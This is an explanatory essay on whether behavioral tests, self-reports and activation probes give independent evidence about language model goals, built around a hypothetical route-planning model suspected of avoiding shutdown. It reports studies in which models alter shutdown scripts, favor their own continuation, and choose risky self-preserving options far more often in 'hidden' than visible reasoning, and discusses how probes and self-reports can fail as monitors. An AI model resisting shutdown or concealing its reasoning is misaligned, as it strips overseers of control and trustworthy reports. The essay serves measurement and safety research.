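# Non-independence of behavioral, self-report and probe measures of language model goals

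## The three measures and why their agreement is treated as evidence

A language model is a computer program that predicts what comes next in a text. Developers train these programs on very large collections of writing and then adjust them to follow instructions. Companies increasingly run them as agents, which read email, edit files and operate other software with little supervision. How safe it is to leave an agent unsupervised depends partly on its goals. A goal here means a model's lasting tendency to bring about some outcome across different situations. A model can have a goal in this sense whether or not it is conscious or feels desire, but one odd act in one odd situation does not amount to a goal.

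Researchers look for a language model's goals in three ways. A behavioral measure is a score computed from what the model chooses or does in test scenarios. A self-report is the model's own statement, when asked, about its goals, preferences, states or reasons. A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to read a property from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Agreement among the three methods counts as three separate confirmations only if each method could have gone wrong without the other two.

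### A model that may be avoiding shutdown

Suppose a delivery firm uses a model to plan its routes, and its engineers suspect the model of avoiding shutdown. They write 200 scenarios in which the model has permission to edit its shutdown script and finds a message that someone will switch it off that evening. It alters the script in 140 of them, so its behavioral score is 0.70. The engineers then ask it how much it wants to keep running, on a scale from 0 to 9, and it answers 7. They also run a probe for "wants to keep running" over the model's activations, and the score is well above the score for neutral text. All three scores are high, and the engineers need to know how much stronger this evidence is than a single high score would be.

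Each number can be explained without a self-preservation goal. The model may have altered the script because it was told to finish the routes but not which instruction took priority. Google DeepMind's interpretability team examined a similar case in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*. In an environment where models had previously resisted shutdown, they stopped resisting once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority. The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about two well-known studies of self-preservation. Both rely on highly salient threats, and the evidence cannot yet distinguish a self-preserving motive from behavior triggered by the scenario's design.

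Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, argue that safety training teaches models to deny any wish to survive, so a direct question mostly elicits the trained denial. They measure choices instead. A model sees benchmark results for a deployed system and a slightly better candidate to replace it, and recommends keeping the old system or upgrading. It does this twice with identical figures, once as the deployed system and once as the candidate. The self-preservation rate is the share of 1,000 scenarios in which the model favors keeping the old system when it is the old system and upgrading when it is the candidate. Across 23 models, the rate ran from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a non-reasoning version of Grok 4. The measure gets around trained denials, but a model that argues for whichever system the prompt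 calls "you" would also score high. That would reflect a habit of playing assigned roles, which need not persist beyond the prompt.

### What happens inside a forward pass

The way a model produces text explains what a probe adds and why it is less separate from the other two methods than it looks. The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then recomputes these lists, with each layer drawing on the tokens that came before. The lists at every layer are called activations. From the last token's list in the final layer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. One such run over the input is called a forward pass. A sampling routine then picks a token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The model produces both the decision to alter the script and the answer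 "7" this way, one token at a time, from activations.

Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, built probes for affective states (wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity) rather than goals. They had a model answer 20 to 24 neutral questions under two opposite instructions, such as to be happy and to be sad. They averaged the activations over each response at a given layer, took the difference between the two groups' means, divided each coordinate by the within-group variance, and scaled the result to length one to get a direction *v*. Any later token with activations *h* gets the probe score *h · v*, which is large when the activations lean toward the "happy" side. They chose the layer whose scores best separated 40 new texts that expressed one pole or the other.

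The delivery firm's engineers could follow the same steps with one instruction to value continued operation and one to be indifferent to it. This would give them a direction that separates two attitudes the model was told to act out. It would not show whether an uninstructed goal, if the model has one, lies along the same direction.

Martorell and Bianchi also collected a self-report by asking the model to rate its state from 0 to 9. They computed the rating from the probabilities of the ten digits at the first token of the answer. When they read the probe at that same position, the rating and the probe score came from a single forward pass, so an accident in that pass can affect both.

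The published study closest to the delivery firm's is *Survive at All Costs* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had a language model write 1,000 test cases combining 20 domains, 10 roles for the AI and 5 kinds of crisis, and crowdworkers checked the results. Each case offers a safe choice that may lead to the agent's shutdown and a risky choice that keeps it running at some cost to ethics or society. In three open models, the researchers extracted a direction for self-preservation and projected the average activations of each response onto it. Responses that ended in the risky choice scored higher. They also tested steering, which means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations to see how its output changes. The models made the risky choice more often when the researchers added the self-preservation direction and less often when they subtracted it.

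An internal measure agreed with a behavioral one, and the steering result suggests that the direction has some effect. But the projections came from the same responses that contained the choices, so a response that argues for staying switched on may score high on self-preservation because of its wording, whatever produced that wording. The study also shows that framing can greatly change a model's stated choice. Lu and colleagues asked each model for two thoughts, one for users to see and one to remain hidden. GPT-5-Chat took the risky option in 0.9% of cases in the visible thought and in 92.7% in the hidden one. The researchers acknowledge that there is no agreed way to find out a model's real thoughts.

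### Convergent validity

If each method is this fragile, combining them is the obvious remedy, and there is a good argument for it. Two models can often act alike on almost every ordinary input while pursuing different goals, and the difference may show only in the rare situations that matter most. Their activations may differ even when their behavior does not. Self-reports are easy to collect and can point to a motive that no one thought to test. Interventions such as steering can create cases where rival explanations predict different results.

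Psychologists worked out the logic of combining measures for tests of personality and intelligence. Convergent validity is evidence that a measure works, drawn from its agreement with different measures of the same thing. The classic paper, *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959), defines validity as "the agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait through maximally different methods". Agreement between maximally similar methods shows only reliability. A bathroom scale that gives the same wrong weight twice is reliable but not valid. The paper borrows an example from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, in which a historian can be confident about a past event if the sources are numerous, agree with one another and are independent. If three chronicles all copied a fourth, their agreement adds no evidence beyond what the fourth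 provides.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the last condition matters. Suppose each of the three measures comes out high 80% of the time when a model has the goal and 20% of the time when it does not. If their errors are independent, all three are high in 51.2% of cases with the goal and 0.8% of cases without it, so agreement on a high result multiplies the odds that the model has the goal by 64. An engineer who initially put the probability of the goal at 10% should raise it to about 88%. If the three measures always rise and fall together, the second and third add no information, so the odds increase only by a factor of 4 and the engineer should raise the probability to about 31%. Real studies fall somewhere between these cases. When the evidence is a correlation across many models or scenarios, a short formula gives the correlation that shared error alone would produce.

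Method variance is variation in scores that comes from how something is measured rather than from the thing measured, and Campbell and Fiske had seen how large it could be. In data on schoolchildren from 1934, two different traits measured by one method correlated far more strongly than one trait measured by two methods. Classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at .74, while their ratings of courtesy correlated at .13 with courtesy scores from a word-association test. The association test was unreliable, which lowers the second figure. Campbell and Fiske asked researchers to choose methods with no prior reason to share method variance. Where the subject rules that out, they wanted the stimuli, settings, observers and scoring procedures to differ as much as possible. They treated independence as a matter of degree, and expected most studies to show at best some agreement beyond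 what the methods have in common.

The three measures are hard to keep independent in a language model because one program produces the choice, the answer and the activations. A shared error source is anything other than the goal that pushes two or more measures in the same direction. An experiment by Lu and colleagues provides an unintended example. They added three sentences to the end of their test cases, telling the model that after shutdown it would be "an inactive, useless entity". The risky choice rate of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, rose from 8.2% to 46.4%, and the projection on the self-preservation direction also rose. A lasting disposition should not depend on three sentences at the end of a prompt.

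There are at least six places where such a source can enter.

- If the target values for training the probe came from the model's own answers, or from prompts much like the test scenarios, the probe learns to reproduce the measure that it should check.
- A question about shutdown becomes part of the conversation that the model processes next, so that asking can change the choices and activations that follow.
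- A rating and a probe score that come from the same activations share whatever that forward pass happened to compute.
- When researchers compute two measures on one scenario set, meaning one collection of test prompts, a phrase that makes the threat vivid can raise both.
- When another language model judges the behavior, its reading habits enter the score, and they may match the habits of the model under test.
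- A model whose training data include many stories of machines that resist shutdown can produce the matching act, the matching statement and the matching activations with no lasting disposition behind them.

Training data are the hardest of these to judge. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) trained models on statements about what the model is, with no preferences, intentions or actions in the text. Each trained version then rejected the operation that would end whatever it had learned to identify with, such as its weights or the single running instance, 8 to 52 percentage points more often than the original model did. The same text can therefore shape both how a model describes itself and what it chooses. But if the new choices held up across very different situations, the training would have created a goal by the definition above, and the measures' agreement would be correct.

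### The objection that there is nothing objective to measure

Some philosophers doubt that better designs would help. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that any score reflects how well a system fits the formal model chosen to describe it.

One objection to behavioral measures is that the same behavior can fit goals described at different levels of granularity. When a mouse runs through a maze to some cheese, its goal may be that piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger, and it may want the cheese now or only want to secure it for later. The run fits all of these. The route-planning model's behavior is ambiguous in the same way, since altering the script fits a goal of staying switched on, of finishing tonight's routes, or of preventing a successor from changing the plan. If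 the engineers build the scenario, question and probe around the first description, all three measures may score high even if one of the other descriptions is more accurate. Independent errors would not prevent this, because the ambiguity is in the hypothesis.

They make two points against probes. First, different systems, or even one system, may implement the same goal in quite different ways, so a probe that works in one place may miss the goal in another. Second, part of a goal can lie outside the system, as when a mouse seeks "something yellow" that happens to be cheese. To support the first point, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is evidence against reading goals off weights across separately trained networks,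 but much weaker evidence against a probe that reads activations within a single model, where the implementation stays fixed.

Their conclusion is also milder than their title. They accept that goal measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings, and they recommend watching how behavior unfolds in realistic simulations. Defining a goal as a disposition across situations concedes part of their case, because a model can have such a disposition without representing the goal internally. A claim about a model's goal then has to name the outcome at the level of detail the tests can distinguish, so "avoids shutdown even after its task is done" is a better candidate than "wants to survive".

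A more practical limit is that most of the direct evidence on whether the three measures agree concerns personality-like traits, affective states and task preferences. Martorell and Bianchi compared ratings with probes for affect. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares models' questionnaire answers with human ratings of their behavior on traits such as verbosity, where the correlation was .40, and deference, where it was −.10. Lu and colleagues studied something closer to a goal, but they compared choices with activations and took no separate self-report. Unlike a trait or a mood, which can show within one conversation, a goal has to persist from one situation to the next. A correlation from a study of wellbeing or verbosity therefore gives a designer some idea of how strongly the methods are linked, but no estimate of how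 well any of them detects a goal.

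## Calculating how much agreement shared error can produce

A correlation needs many scores, so suppose the delivery firm's engineers widen their test to 50 language models. Each model gets a behavioral score, a self-report and a probe score for avoiding shutdown. The engineers standardize each set of scores: they subtract the average and divide by the standard deviation, so that every set has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. They can then write any one score as a sum of three parts:

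*score = aG + bS + e*

*G* is the strength of the model's goal. *S* is a shared error source, such as the amount of fiction about machines resisting shutdown in the model's training data. Both also have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The private noise, *e*, affects only that one measure. The weights *a* and *b* are loadings. A goal loading of 0.3 means that a model one standard deviation above average on the goal tends to score 0.3 standard deviations above average on the measure. The square of a loading is a share of the variance in scores, so in this case the goal accounts for 9% of it.

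### From loadings to correlations

The correlation between two standardized scores is the average of their product across all the models. Multiplying one three-part sum by another gives nine terms. If the goal, the shared source and the two noise terms are unrelated to one another, seven of the nine average out to zero. *G*² and *S*² each average 1, which leaves

*r = a₁a₂ + b₁b₂*

The correlation between two measures is the product of their goal loadings plus the product of their shared-error loadings. If the behavioral score and the self-report both have goal loadings of 0.3 and shared-error loadings of 0.6, they correlate at 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.45, and shared error accounts for four fifths of the correlation. Two measures with goal loadings of 0.67 and no shared error also correlate at about 0.45, so engineers cannot distinguish the two cases from the correlation alone.

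A third measure does not show which case holds, because three correlations cannot determine six unknown loadings. If it has the same loadings as the other two, all three correlations are 0.45 in both cases. But when the engineers average the three scores for each model, the average correlates with the goal at 0.84 if the measures share no error and at 0.38 if shared error dominates. In the second case, adding more measures with loadings of 0.3 on the goal and 0.6 on the shared error would never raise the average's correlation with the goal above 0.45.

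Shared error can also hide a goal. Suppose a model's training data present self-preserving machines as both common and wrong, so the model acts like one in test scenarios but denies any wish to preserve itself when asked. This shared source raises the behavioral score and lowers the self-report score. If its loadings on the two measures are 0.6 and −0.6, the correlation is 0.09 − 0.36 = −0.27, although both measures respond to the goal. Loadings of 0.3 and −0.3 would make the correlation zero. A gap between what models say and what they do is therefore weak evidence that neither measure works.

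The formula makes two assumptions that are worth checking before using it. The first is that the goal and the shared source are uncorrelated. Training text that shapes how models talk about shutdown may also shape what they pursue, and if *G* and *S* correlate at 0.2, the example's 0.45 becomes 0.52. The second is that the goal varies. It can vary across 50 models, but a lasting disposition stays the same across 200 scenarios given to a single model. In that case, *G* can only represent how strongly each scenario engages the disposition, and *S* may represent how vividly each scenario describes the threat.

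### When a probe copies its labels

A probe fitted to behavioral scores has a more direct tie to them than a common influence, because the fitting procedure adjusts the probe until it reproduces those scores as closely as it can. Suppose the behavioral score *B* correlates at 0.3 with the goal, and the probe score *P* matches the behavioral score at 0.86, a level that at least one published probe has reached. Then

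*P = 0.86B + u*

where *u* is the fitting error. Multiplying both sides by *G* and averaging gives the probe's correlation with the goal, which is 0.86 × 0.3 plus the average of *uG*. If the fitting error is unrelated to the goal, the last term is zero and the probe correlates at only about 0.26 with the goal. An engineer who sees 0.86 may think the activations have strongly confirmed the behavior. In this case the probe is a slightly worse copy of the behavioral score.

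If behavior and self-report correlate at 0.45, a probe that only copies behavior, and correlates with it at 0.86, will correlate with the self-report at 0.86 × 0.45 = 0.39. The engineers then have three positive correlations from measures that may each correlate with the goal at 0.3 or less. They can compare the predicted 0.39 with the observed correlation between probe and self-report. A value close to 0.39 suggests that the probe has added nothing to the behavioral score. A much higher value would mean that the probe and the self-report have something else in common, which could be the goal or a different source of error.

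The proviso about fitting error matters because a probe can be better than its labels. Part of any behavioral score comes from random token sampling, which cannot affect activations recorded before the model starts its answer. A probe fitted to noisy choices may therefore recover the systematic part of the behavior more cleanly than the choices do. The equation is then reversed to *B = 0.86P + w*, where *w* is the part of the behavior that the probe does not predict. If *w* is unrelated to the goal, the probe's correlation with the goal is 0.3 ÷ 0.86, or about 0.35. This gain is small and comes only from removing chance, so any shared source that influences the behavior still influences the probe. With no assumption about the errors, correlations of 0.86 between probe and behavior and 0.3 between behavior and goal allow any correlation between probe and goal from −0.23 to 0.74.

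### The effective number of measures

Averaging several measures helps because their private noise partly cancels. Take *n* measures that respond equally to the goal, with errors of the same variance *v*, and let *r* now be the correlation between any two of those errors. The variance of the average error is *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. If the errors were independent, *m* measures would have an average error with variance *v/m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number of measures:

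*m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)*

Three measures whose errors correlate at 0.6 count as 3/2.2, or about 1.4, independent measures. At a correlation of 0.2, they count as about 2.1. As the number of measures *n* grows, the effective number approaches 1/*r*, where *r* is the error correlation, so at a correlation of 0.6 even a hundred measures count as fewer than 1.7 independent ones.

The *r* in this formula is the correlation between the measures' errors, which engineers do not observe, and not the correlation between their scores. In the example with loadings of 0.3 and 0.6, everything except the goal part is error. The error variance is 0.91, of which 0.36 is shared, so the errors correlate at 0.40 and three measures count as 1.7 independent ones. With goal loadings of 0.67 and no shared error, they count as 3. The scores correlate at 0.45 in both cases, so an engineer who used that correlation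 would get 1.6 each time. The error correlation has to come from knowing how the measures were built, or from testing them on models whose goals are already known.

The effective number, *m*, also gives estimates between the engineers' two earlier ones, which were 31% for measures that always rise and fall together and 88% for independent measures. If the errors follow a normal distribution and all three scores are equal, the three results together multiply the odds by 4 to the power *m*, where 4 is the multiplier for a single high result. At an error correlation of 0.6, the combined multiplier is about 6.6, which raises the engineers' estimate from 10% to 42%.

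### What psychologists found about method variance

The longest record of how large shared loadings get in practice comes from psychology, where the subjects are people and the measures are mostly questionnaires and ratings. *Common Method Bias* (Podsakoff, Podsakoff and colleagues, 2023) gathered seven studies that had split the variance of such scores into parts. Most of the studies used published multitrait-multimethod matrices, which are tables of correlations among several traits, each measured by several methods. On average, the trait accounted for 41% of the variance, the method for 24% and random error for 33%. The method's share ranged from 18% to 32%.

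In the formula, these averages correspond to a trait loading of 0.64 and a method loading of 0.49. Two scores from the same method would therefore correlate at 0.24 even if the underlying traits were unrelated. The engineers' shared loading of 0.6, or 36% of the variance, is higher than any of the seven estimates, so it is a bad case by the standards of human questionnaires. It is not known whether it is also a bad case for language models.

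The share also depends on what people are rating. In one of the seven studies, three people at each of 164 manufacturing plants rated the plant's market performance. Method variance made up 4% of the variance in ratings of price and 25% in ratings of product quality. Price may be easier to check. If so, a count of altered shutdown scripts should be less affected by method variance than a model's own rating of how much it wants to keep running.

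Podsakoff and colleagues also compared correlations between two variables rated by one person with correlations between the same variables rated by different people. They used 233 correlations from 59 meta-analyses, covering variables such as personality traits, work attitudes, leadership and job performance. The correlation was on average 1.6 to 2.5 times as large when one person rated both variables, depending on whether the variables were desirable or undesirable qualities. Measuring both variables on the same occasion, rather than on different occasions, multiplied the correlation by only 0.94 to 1.44. Shared error may not explain all of the difference between using one rater and using two, because a supervisor sees less of an employee's attitudes than the employee does, and poorer information also lowers a correlation.

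Small features of a questionnaire also affect how strongly answers correlate. Podsakoff and colleagues cite an experiment in which two questions about the same thing correlated at 0.62 when adjacent and at 0.35 when separated by at least six positions. In another study they cite, the average correlation between job stress and job satisfaction was 0.50, but only 0.21 after controlling for the effect of item wording.

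Method variance sometimes lowers correlations. In the comparison of raters, using one rater lowered the correlation for some pairs of variables. According to Podsakoff and colleagues, method variance inflates the correlation between two measures if their method effects correlate more strongly than the measures would with those effects removed, and deflates it if the method effects correlate less strongly. Suppose two measures have goal loadings of 0.67 and method loadings of 0.5, but the methods are so different that their effects correlate at only 0.2. The measures correlate at 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.50. They would correlate at 0.60 without any method variance, because method variance that the measures mostly don't share acts like noise.

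Researchers still disagree about how much common method bias matters. *Common Method Biases in Behavioral Research* (Podsakoff, Lee and colleagues, 2003) concluded that many researchers were not controlling it effectively. In a later review, Podsakoff and colleagues list Bozionelos and Simmering (2022), in *Methodological Threat or Myth?*, among those who consider the danger exaggerated, and note that some critics have called it an urban legend.

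These averages may help explain why researchers disagree about whether method variance matters. If two traits correlate at ρ and one method measures both, the expected observed correlation is 0.41ρ + 0.24. Random error lowers the observed correlation and shared method raises it, and the two effects cancel when ρ is about 0.41. A researcher studying moderately related attitudes can therefore ignore method variance and still get roughly the right answer. Engineers measuring a language model's goals can't count on this, because their measures may have no goal in common, and at ρ = 0 the entire expected correlation of 0.24 is error from the shared method.

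In *A New Perspective on Method Variance*, Spector, Rosen and colleagues (2019) criticize the idea that a method has a single effect that all its scores share. They argue that several sources affect each measured variable. The formula can accommodate this, since each source adds its own product of loadings, and products with opposite signs may cancel. But a single figure for the method variance of self-reports then means little, and a designer has to identify which sources affect both measures in each pair. Larry Williams co-wrote both this paper and the 2023 review, so the two positions are closer than the talk of legends implies.

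### Dependent evidence that still confirms

Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, found exceptions to the variety-of-evidence thesis from philosophy of science. The thesis is that, other things being equal, a more varied set of evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly than a less varied one. It fits with the fact that the effective number can never exceed *n* when errors correlate positively, which suggests that varied evidence is better. In their model, an instrument is either perfectly reliable or a randomizer, which gives a positive report with a fixed probability whatever the facts are, and no one knows which kind it is.

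In their worked example, the hypothesis has a prior probability of 50%. It predicts a consequence that occurs 90% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 10% of the time if it is false. The instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable. If it is unreliable, it reports the consequence 20% of the time, whether or not the consequence occurs. One positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis to 65%. A second raises it to 77% if it comes from an independent instrument of the same quality, but to 80% if it comes from the same instrument.

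Agreement between reports from one instrument is also evidence about the instrument. A randomizer would give two positive reports in a row only 4% of the time, so two in a row suggest that the instrument is not a randomizer. Bovens and Hartmann show that, for this reason, two positive reports from a single instrument can support a hypothesis more strongly than one from each of two independent instruments. This happens whenever the chance that an instrument is unreliable, multiplied by the chance that an unreliable one reports negative, exceeds one half. The formula for the effective number leaves this out because it treats the size of the errors as known. Engineers who doubt that a probe works at all don't know the size of its errors, so for them consistent results are partly evidence about the probe.

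Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, replies that faulty scientific instruments rarely behave like randomizers. His main example is OPERA, a physics experiment that reported neutrinos traveling faster than light, apparently because of a defect in its detector. Repeating the measurement on the same equipment would have repeated the error. ICARUS, another experiment, used the same neutrino beam with a different detector, so it could expose a fault in OPERA's detector but not one in the beam. Claveau therefore models a faulty instrument as stuck on "positive" or "negative" instead of as a randomizer. A second report from the same instrument then always matches the first and adds nothing, and two independent instruments always provide more confirmation than one used twice. With the numbers from the worked example, the two models compare as follows.

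| Evidence | Faulty instrument answers at random | Faulty instrument is stuck on one answer |
|---|---|---|
| One positive report | 65% | 65% |
| Second positive report, same instrument | 80% | 65% |
| Second positive report, independent instrument | 77% | 77% |

Measures of language models can have both random errors and errors that repeat every time. If engineers ask a model the same question 20 times, each answer depends partly on the random choice of tokens, so 20 answers close to 7 show that the first 7 was not an accident of sampling. A model trained to deny a goal, however, will keep denying it whether or not it has the goal, like an instrument stuck on one reading. A probe fitted to behavioral scores has nearly the same problem, because it is fitted to agree with them. Agreement raises trust in a measure only if a faulty version of that measure had a fair chance of disagreeing.

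Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, describes a model he developed with Osimani that falls between these two. Reliable sources sometimes make mistakes, and unreliable ones lean toward positive reports without always giving them. In this model, a single source supports a hypothesis more strongly than two independent ones only if an unreliable source's positive reports separate true hypotheses from false ones better than a reliable source's do, which would be strange for an unreliable source.

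Landes also corrects part of Claveau's argument. Claveau had extended his model to partly independent sources and found cases in which more independence meant less confirmation, all involving sources with less than an 18% chance of being reliable. Landes shows that Claveau's measure of partial independence produces negative probabilities for some settings. With a simpler, linear measure, the exceptions in Claveau's model disappear, but those that Bovens and Hartmann found remain.

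Evidence can also vary in what it tests, and here the exceptions are harder to dismiss. Claveau and Grenier (2019), in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, keep the stuck instruments but let the hypothesis have more than one observable consequence. Their main example can be adapted to a shutdown test. Suppose a model with the goal would alter its shutdown script in a third of scenarios and a model without it in 1%. A judge reads each transcript and decides whether the model altered the script. The judge has a 75% chance of being reliable and about an 8% chance of saying yes to everything. One positive verdict raises the probability that the model has the goal from 50% to 79%. A second leaves it at 79% if it is on the same scenario, but lowers it to 67% if it is on a different one.

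The drop occurs because even a model with the goal would seldom alter the script twice in two tries, so a judge that always gives a positive verdict becomes the better explanation. The probability of such a judge rises from 8% to 39% after the first verdict and to 67% after the second. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb". Landes finds the same flaw in how they model partial independence, but this example does not depend on that model, because a single judge gives both verdicts. If a second judge with independent faults had scored the second scenario, the same two positive verdicts would have raised the hypothesis's probability to 93%.

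## Finding out where a probe's labels came from

Fitting a probe requires a target value, or label, for every training example. Researchers have taken labels from the model's choices, its answers to questions about itself, an instruction to act a role, their own reading of what the model intended, and facts about the model's surroundings. The source of the labels determines which of the other measures the probe can check. For example, a probe fitted to a model's choices cannot confirm those choices, even though it reads the model's activations rather than its output.

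### How labels enter a probe

The simplest way to fit a probe is to take the difference between two averages, which was the core of Martorell and Bianchi's method. Suppose the delivery firm's engineers record activations from four shutdown scenarios, with two numbers per activation instead of thousands: (4, 1), (3, 3), (1, 1) and (0, 3). The model altered its shutdown script in the first two scenarios. The activations from those two average (3.5, 2), the other two average (0.5, 2), and the difference, (3, 0), is the probe's direction. To score a new activation, the engineers multiply it by the direction, coordinate by coordinate, and add the results, so only the activation's first coordinate affects its score.

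Suppose they label the same four activations by self-report instead. The model said it wanted to keep running in the (3, 3) and (0, 3) scenarios, so the direction becomes (−1, 2). The (4, 1) scenario has the highest score on the choice probe and the lowest on the self-report probe, although the model and its activations are the same.

Ridge regression suits labels that are numbers on a scale. It predicts each label *y* from the activations *x* as *w · x + b*, and picks the weights *w* and the constant *b* that make this total as small as possible:

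*Σ(y − w · x − b)² + α|w|²*

The sum measures how far the probe's predictions are from its labels. The other term penalizes large weights, and α sets the strength of that penalty. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues fitted probes with 5,376 weights to 4,000 examples in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026). Without the penalty, a probe with more weights than examples can reproduce almost any set of labels exactly, including random numbers. Researchers therefore choose α using examples kept out of the fit, and report results on a third set. Neither the penalty nor the use of held-out examples shows whether the labels are right.

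### Task preferences in Gemma-3-27B

Gilg and colleagues studied task preferences, meaning which of two tasks a model completes when it can only do one. These are narrower than goals. Their work first appeared as an online post, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, about Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. They collected 10,000 prompts, ranging from competition mathematics to harmful requests, and showed the model two at a time. They estimated a utility μ for each task from about 15 comparisons, assuming that the model chooses task A over task B with probability Φ(μ_A − μ_B), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Equal utilities therefore give 50%, and a difference of 1 gives about 84%. Utilities from three repeat runs correlated at 0.94 with the original utilities.

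They then recorded activations at layer 31 of 62 while the model read a single task, with no choice to make, and fitted a ridge probe to predict that task's utility. Because the model was not choosing at the time, an accident in the forward pass that produced a choice could not also affect the probe score. The probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with utilities from a new round of choices over new tasks. The probe correctly predicted the model's choice between two tasks 77% of the time. The ceiling was about 87%, because the utilities themselves do not fit the choices perfectly.

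Testing a probe on new tasks rules out memorization of individual prompts, but it is a weak test. Gilg and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the activations, fitted a new probe to what remained, and repeated the process. The later probes predicted the model's choices on new tasks from the same mix of topics almost as well as the original did, but they failed on topics missing from their training data. Many directions in the activations can therefore predict a model's choices on familiar topics, perhaps by picking up features that matter only within one topic.

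In the harder test, the researchers trained the post's probe on 11 of 12 topics and tested it on the remaining one. The correlation was still 0.82, so the probe is unlikely to be merely recognizing mathematics problems, which the model prefers. It could still be responding to something that occurs across topics, such as how harmful or tedious a request sounds.

Two comparisons tested how much of the probe's score the wording of a task could explain. A probe on the pretrained base model, the version from before Google trained it to follow instructions, scored 0.63. A probe on a small text encoder, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers, scored 0.35 on unseen topics. A commenter objected that an encoder with 22 million parameters was not a fair baseline, and the post's author reran the test with a much larger encoder, which came close to the pretrained model's score. The gap between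 the probe and a text-only baseline is therefore closer to 0.2 than to the 0.47 from the original comparison.

The later paper adopted the larger encoder. The paper's probes reached 0.867 on Gemma and 0.943 on Qwen-3.5-122B, or 0.834 and 0.872 on unseen topics, and beat the encoder on both models. But the researchers fitted the encoder's probe to the same utilities, and they acknowledge that it may also have learned something evaluative. The encoder's probe outperformed the model's own probe in one test of telling harmful requests from benign ones. A text-only baseline shows how well the wording predicts the labels, but comparing a probe with it may understate what is specific to the model.

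#### Changing the preferences

If a probe reads only the task, its scores should not change when the model's preference changes but the task stays the same. The researchers added system prompts such as "You hate cheese", and the probe's scores for cheese-related tasks moved with the model's choices (correlation 0.95). They also wrote ten-sentence biographies that differed only in one sentence about an interest. The probe ranked the matching task first out of 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons.

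These results rule out a probe that ignores context, but not one that reads it shallowly, because a system prompt that praises cheese affects the activations as well as the choices. Gilg and colleagues accept that their tests do not exclude every explanation based on instruction following or on how prominent a task is in its context.

The probe predicted preferences less well when the model played some characters. In the post, a probe trained on the model's default behavior predicted the preferences of a practical Midwesterner with a correlation of 0.74 and those of a devoted aesthete with 0.73. The correlation was 0.38 for a villain and −0.16 for a sadist, whose favorite topic was harmful requests. The paper tested a sadist with much the same description and found a correlation of +0.243. The default utilities correlated at −0.146 with this character's, so the paper's probe did better than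 one that only copied the default choices. The post and the paper differ in their tasks and in the token at which they read activations, among other things, so I would not rely on either number alone.

The paper also shows how much the label source matters. For 30 pairs of characters, the researchers trained a probe on one character's choices and applied it to another character's activations. The probe's scores correlated at 0.43 on average with the choices of the character under test, and at 0.674 with the choices of the character who had supplied the labels. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B into a sadist instead of prompting it to act as one, transfer between the sadist and the default assistant was close to zero, at −0.10 in one direction and +0.05 in the other. Transfer was better for eleven milder characters trained into a small Llama model.

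#### Steering the choices

In the post, steering moved the probability of choosing a task by about 17 percentage points, on 300 pairs where the model did not already have a firm favorite. A random direction had no measurable effect. In the paper, adding the direction to one task's tokens and subtracting it from the other's moved Gemma's probability of choosing the first task from about 0.01 to about 0.99. The paper's steering was applied at layer 23, where a sweep had found the strongest effect, while the post's direction came from layer 31.

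This shows that the direction influences behavior, at least in Gemma. In a pilot on Qwen with ten pairs, the probe predicted utilities even better, but steering moved choices by only 0.06. Removing the direction from Gemma's activations left 98% to 99% of choices unchanged, so the model can evidently choose without it.

None of these checks makes the probe independent of behavior, because the labels, the test utilities and the outcome of steering all come from the model's choices. Any quirk of the choice procedure affects all three. When the researchers repeated the work on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, it refused about 35% of the time on harmful requests, which probably distorted the utilities for that topic. A probe fitted to those utilities would learn part of the distortion, and it would still agree with a new round of choices because the same distortion would affect them.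 By the copying formula, a probe that adds no information beyond the choices could agree with them at 0.86.

One result in the post uses ratings, which were not used to make the labels. When the researchers steered the model while it rated single tasks, its ratings rose from mostly "bad" to between "neutral" and "good". The effect appeared in two of three answer formats, and only when they steered at the start of the model's turn or during its answer. It may also reflect a general push toward positive words. In the paper, the direction used for steering also separated true from false statements by about 1.9 standard deviations on Gemma, so it represents something broader than liking for a task.

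### Labels from the environment

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, took labels from outside the model. They gave GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid and had it move one square at a time toward a goal square. They then trained classifiers to predict what a square contained from the model's activations and the square's coordinates. The labels came from the grid itself and were agent, goal, wall, open floor, and padding beyond the grid's edge. A small neural network classified about 70% of squares correctly, and a linear probe 39%.

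The researchers used the network's answers to draw the map that the model's activations seemed to encode, then calculated the best moves on it. The model's moves were optimal on this decoded map 82.5% of the time. The map probe's labels were not based on moves, so the fitting procedure did not build in this agreement. But the text of the grid shapes both the activations and the moves, and any accurate map would predict most of a competent navigator's moves. The true grid predicts the model's moves slightly better than the decoded one, at about 87% averaged over grid sizes.

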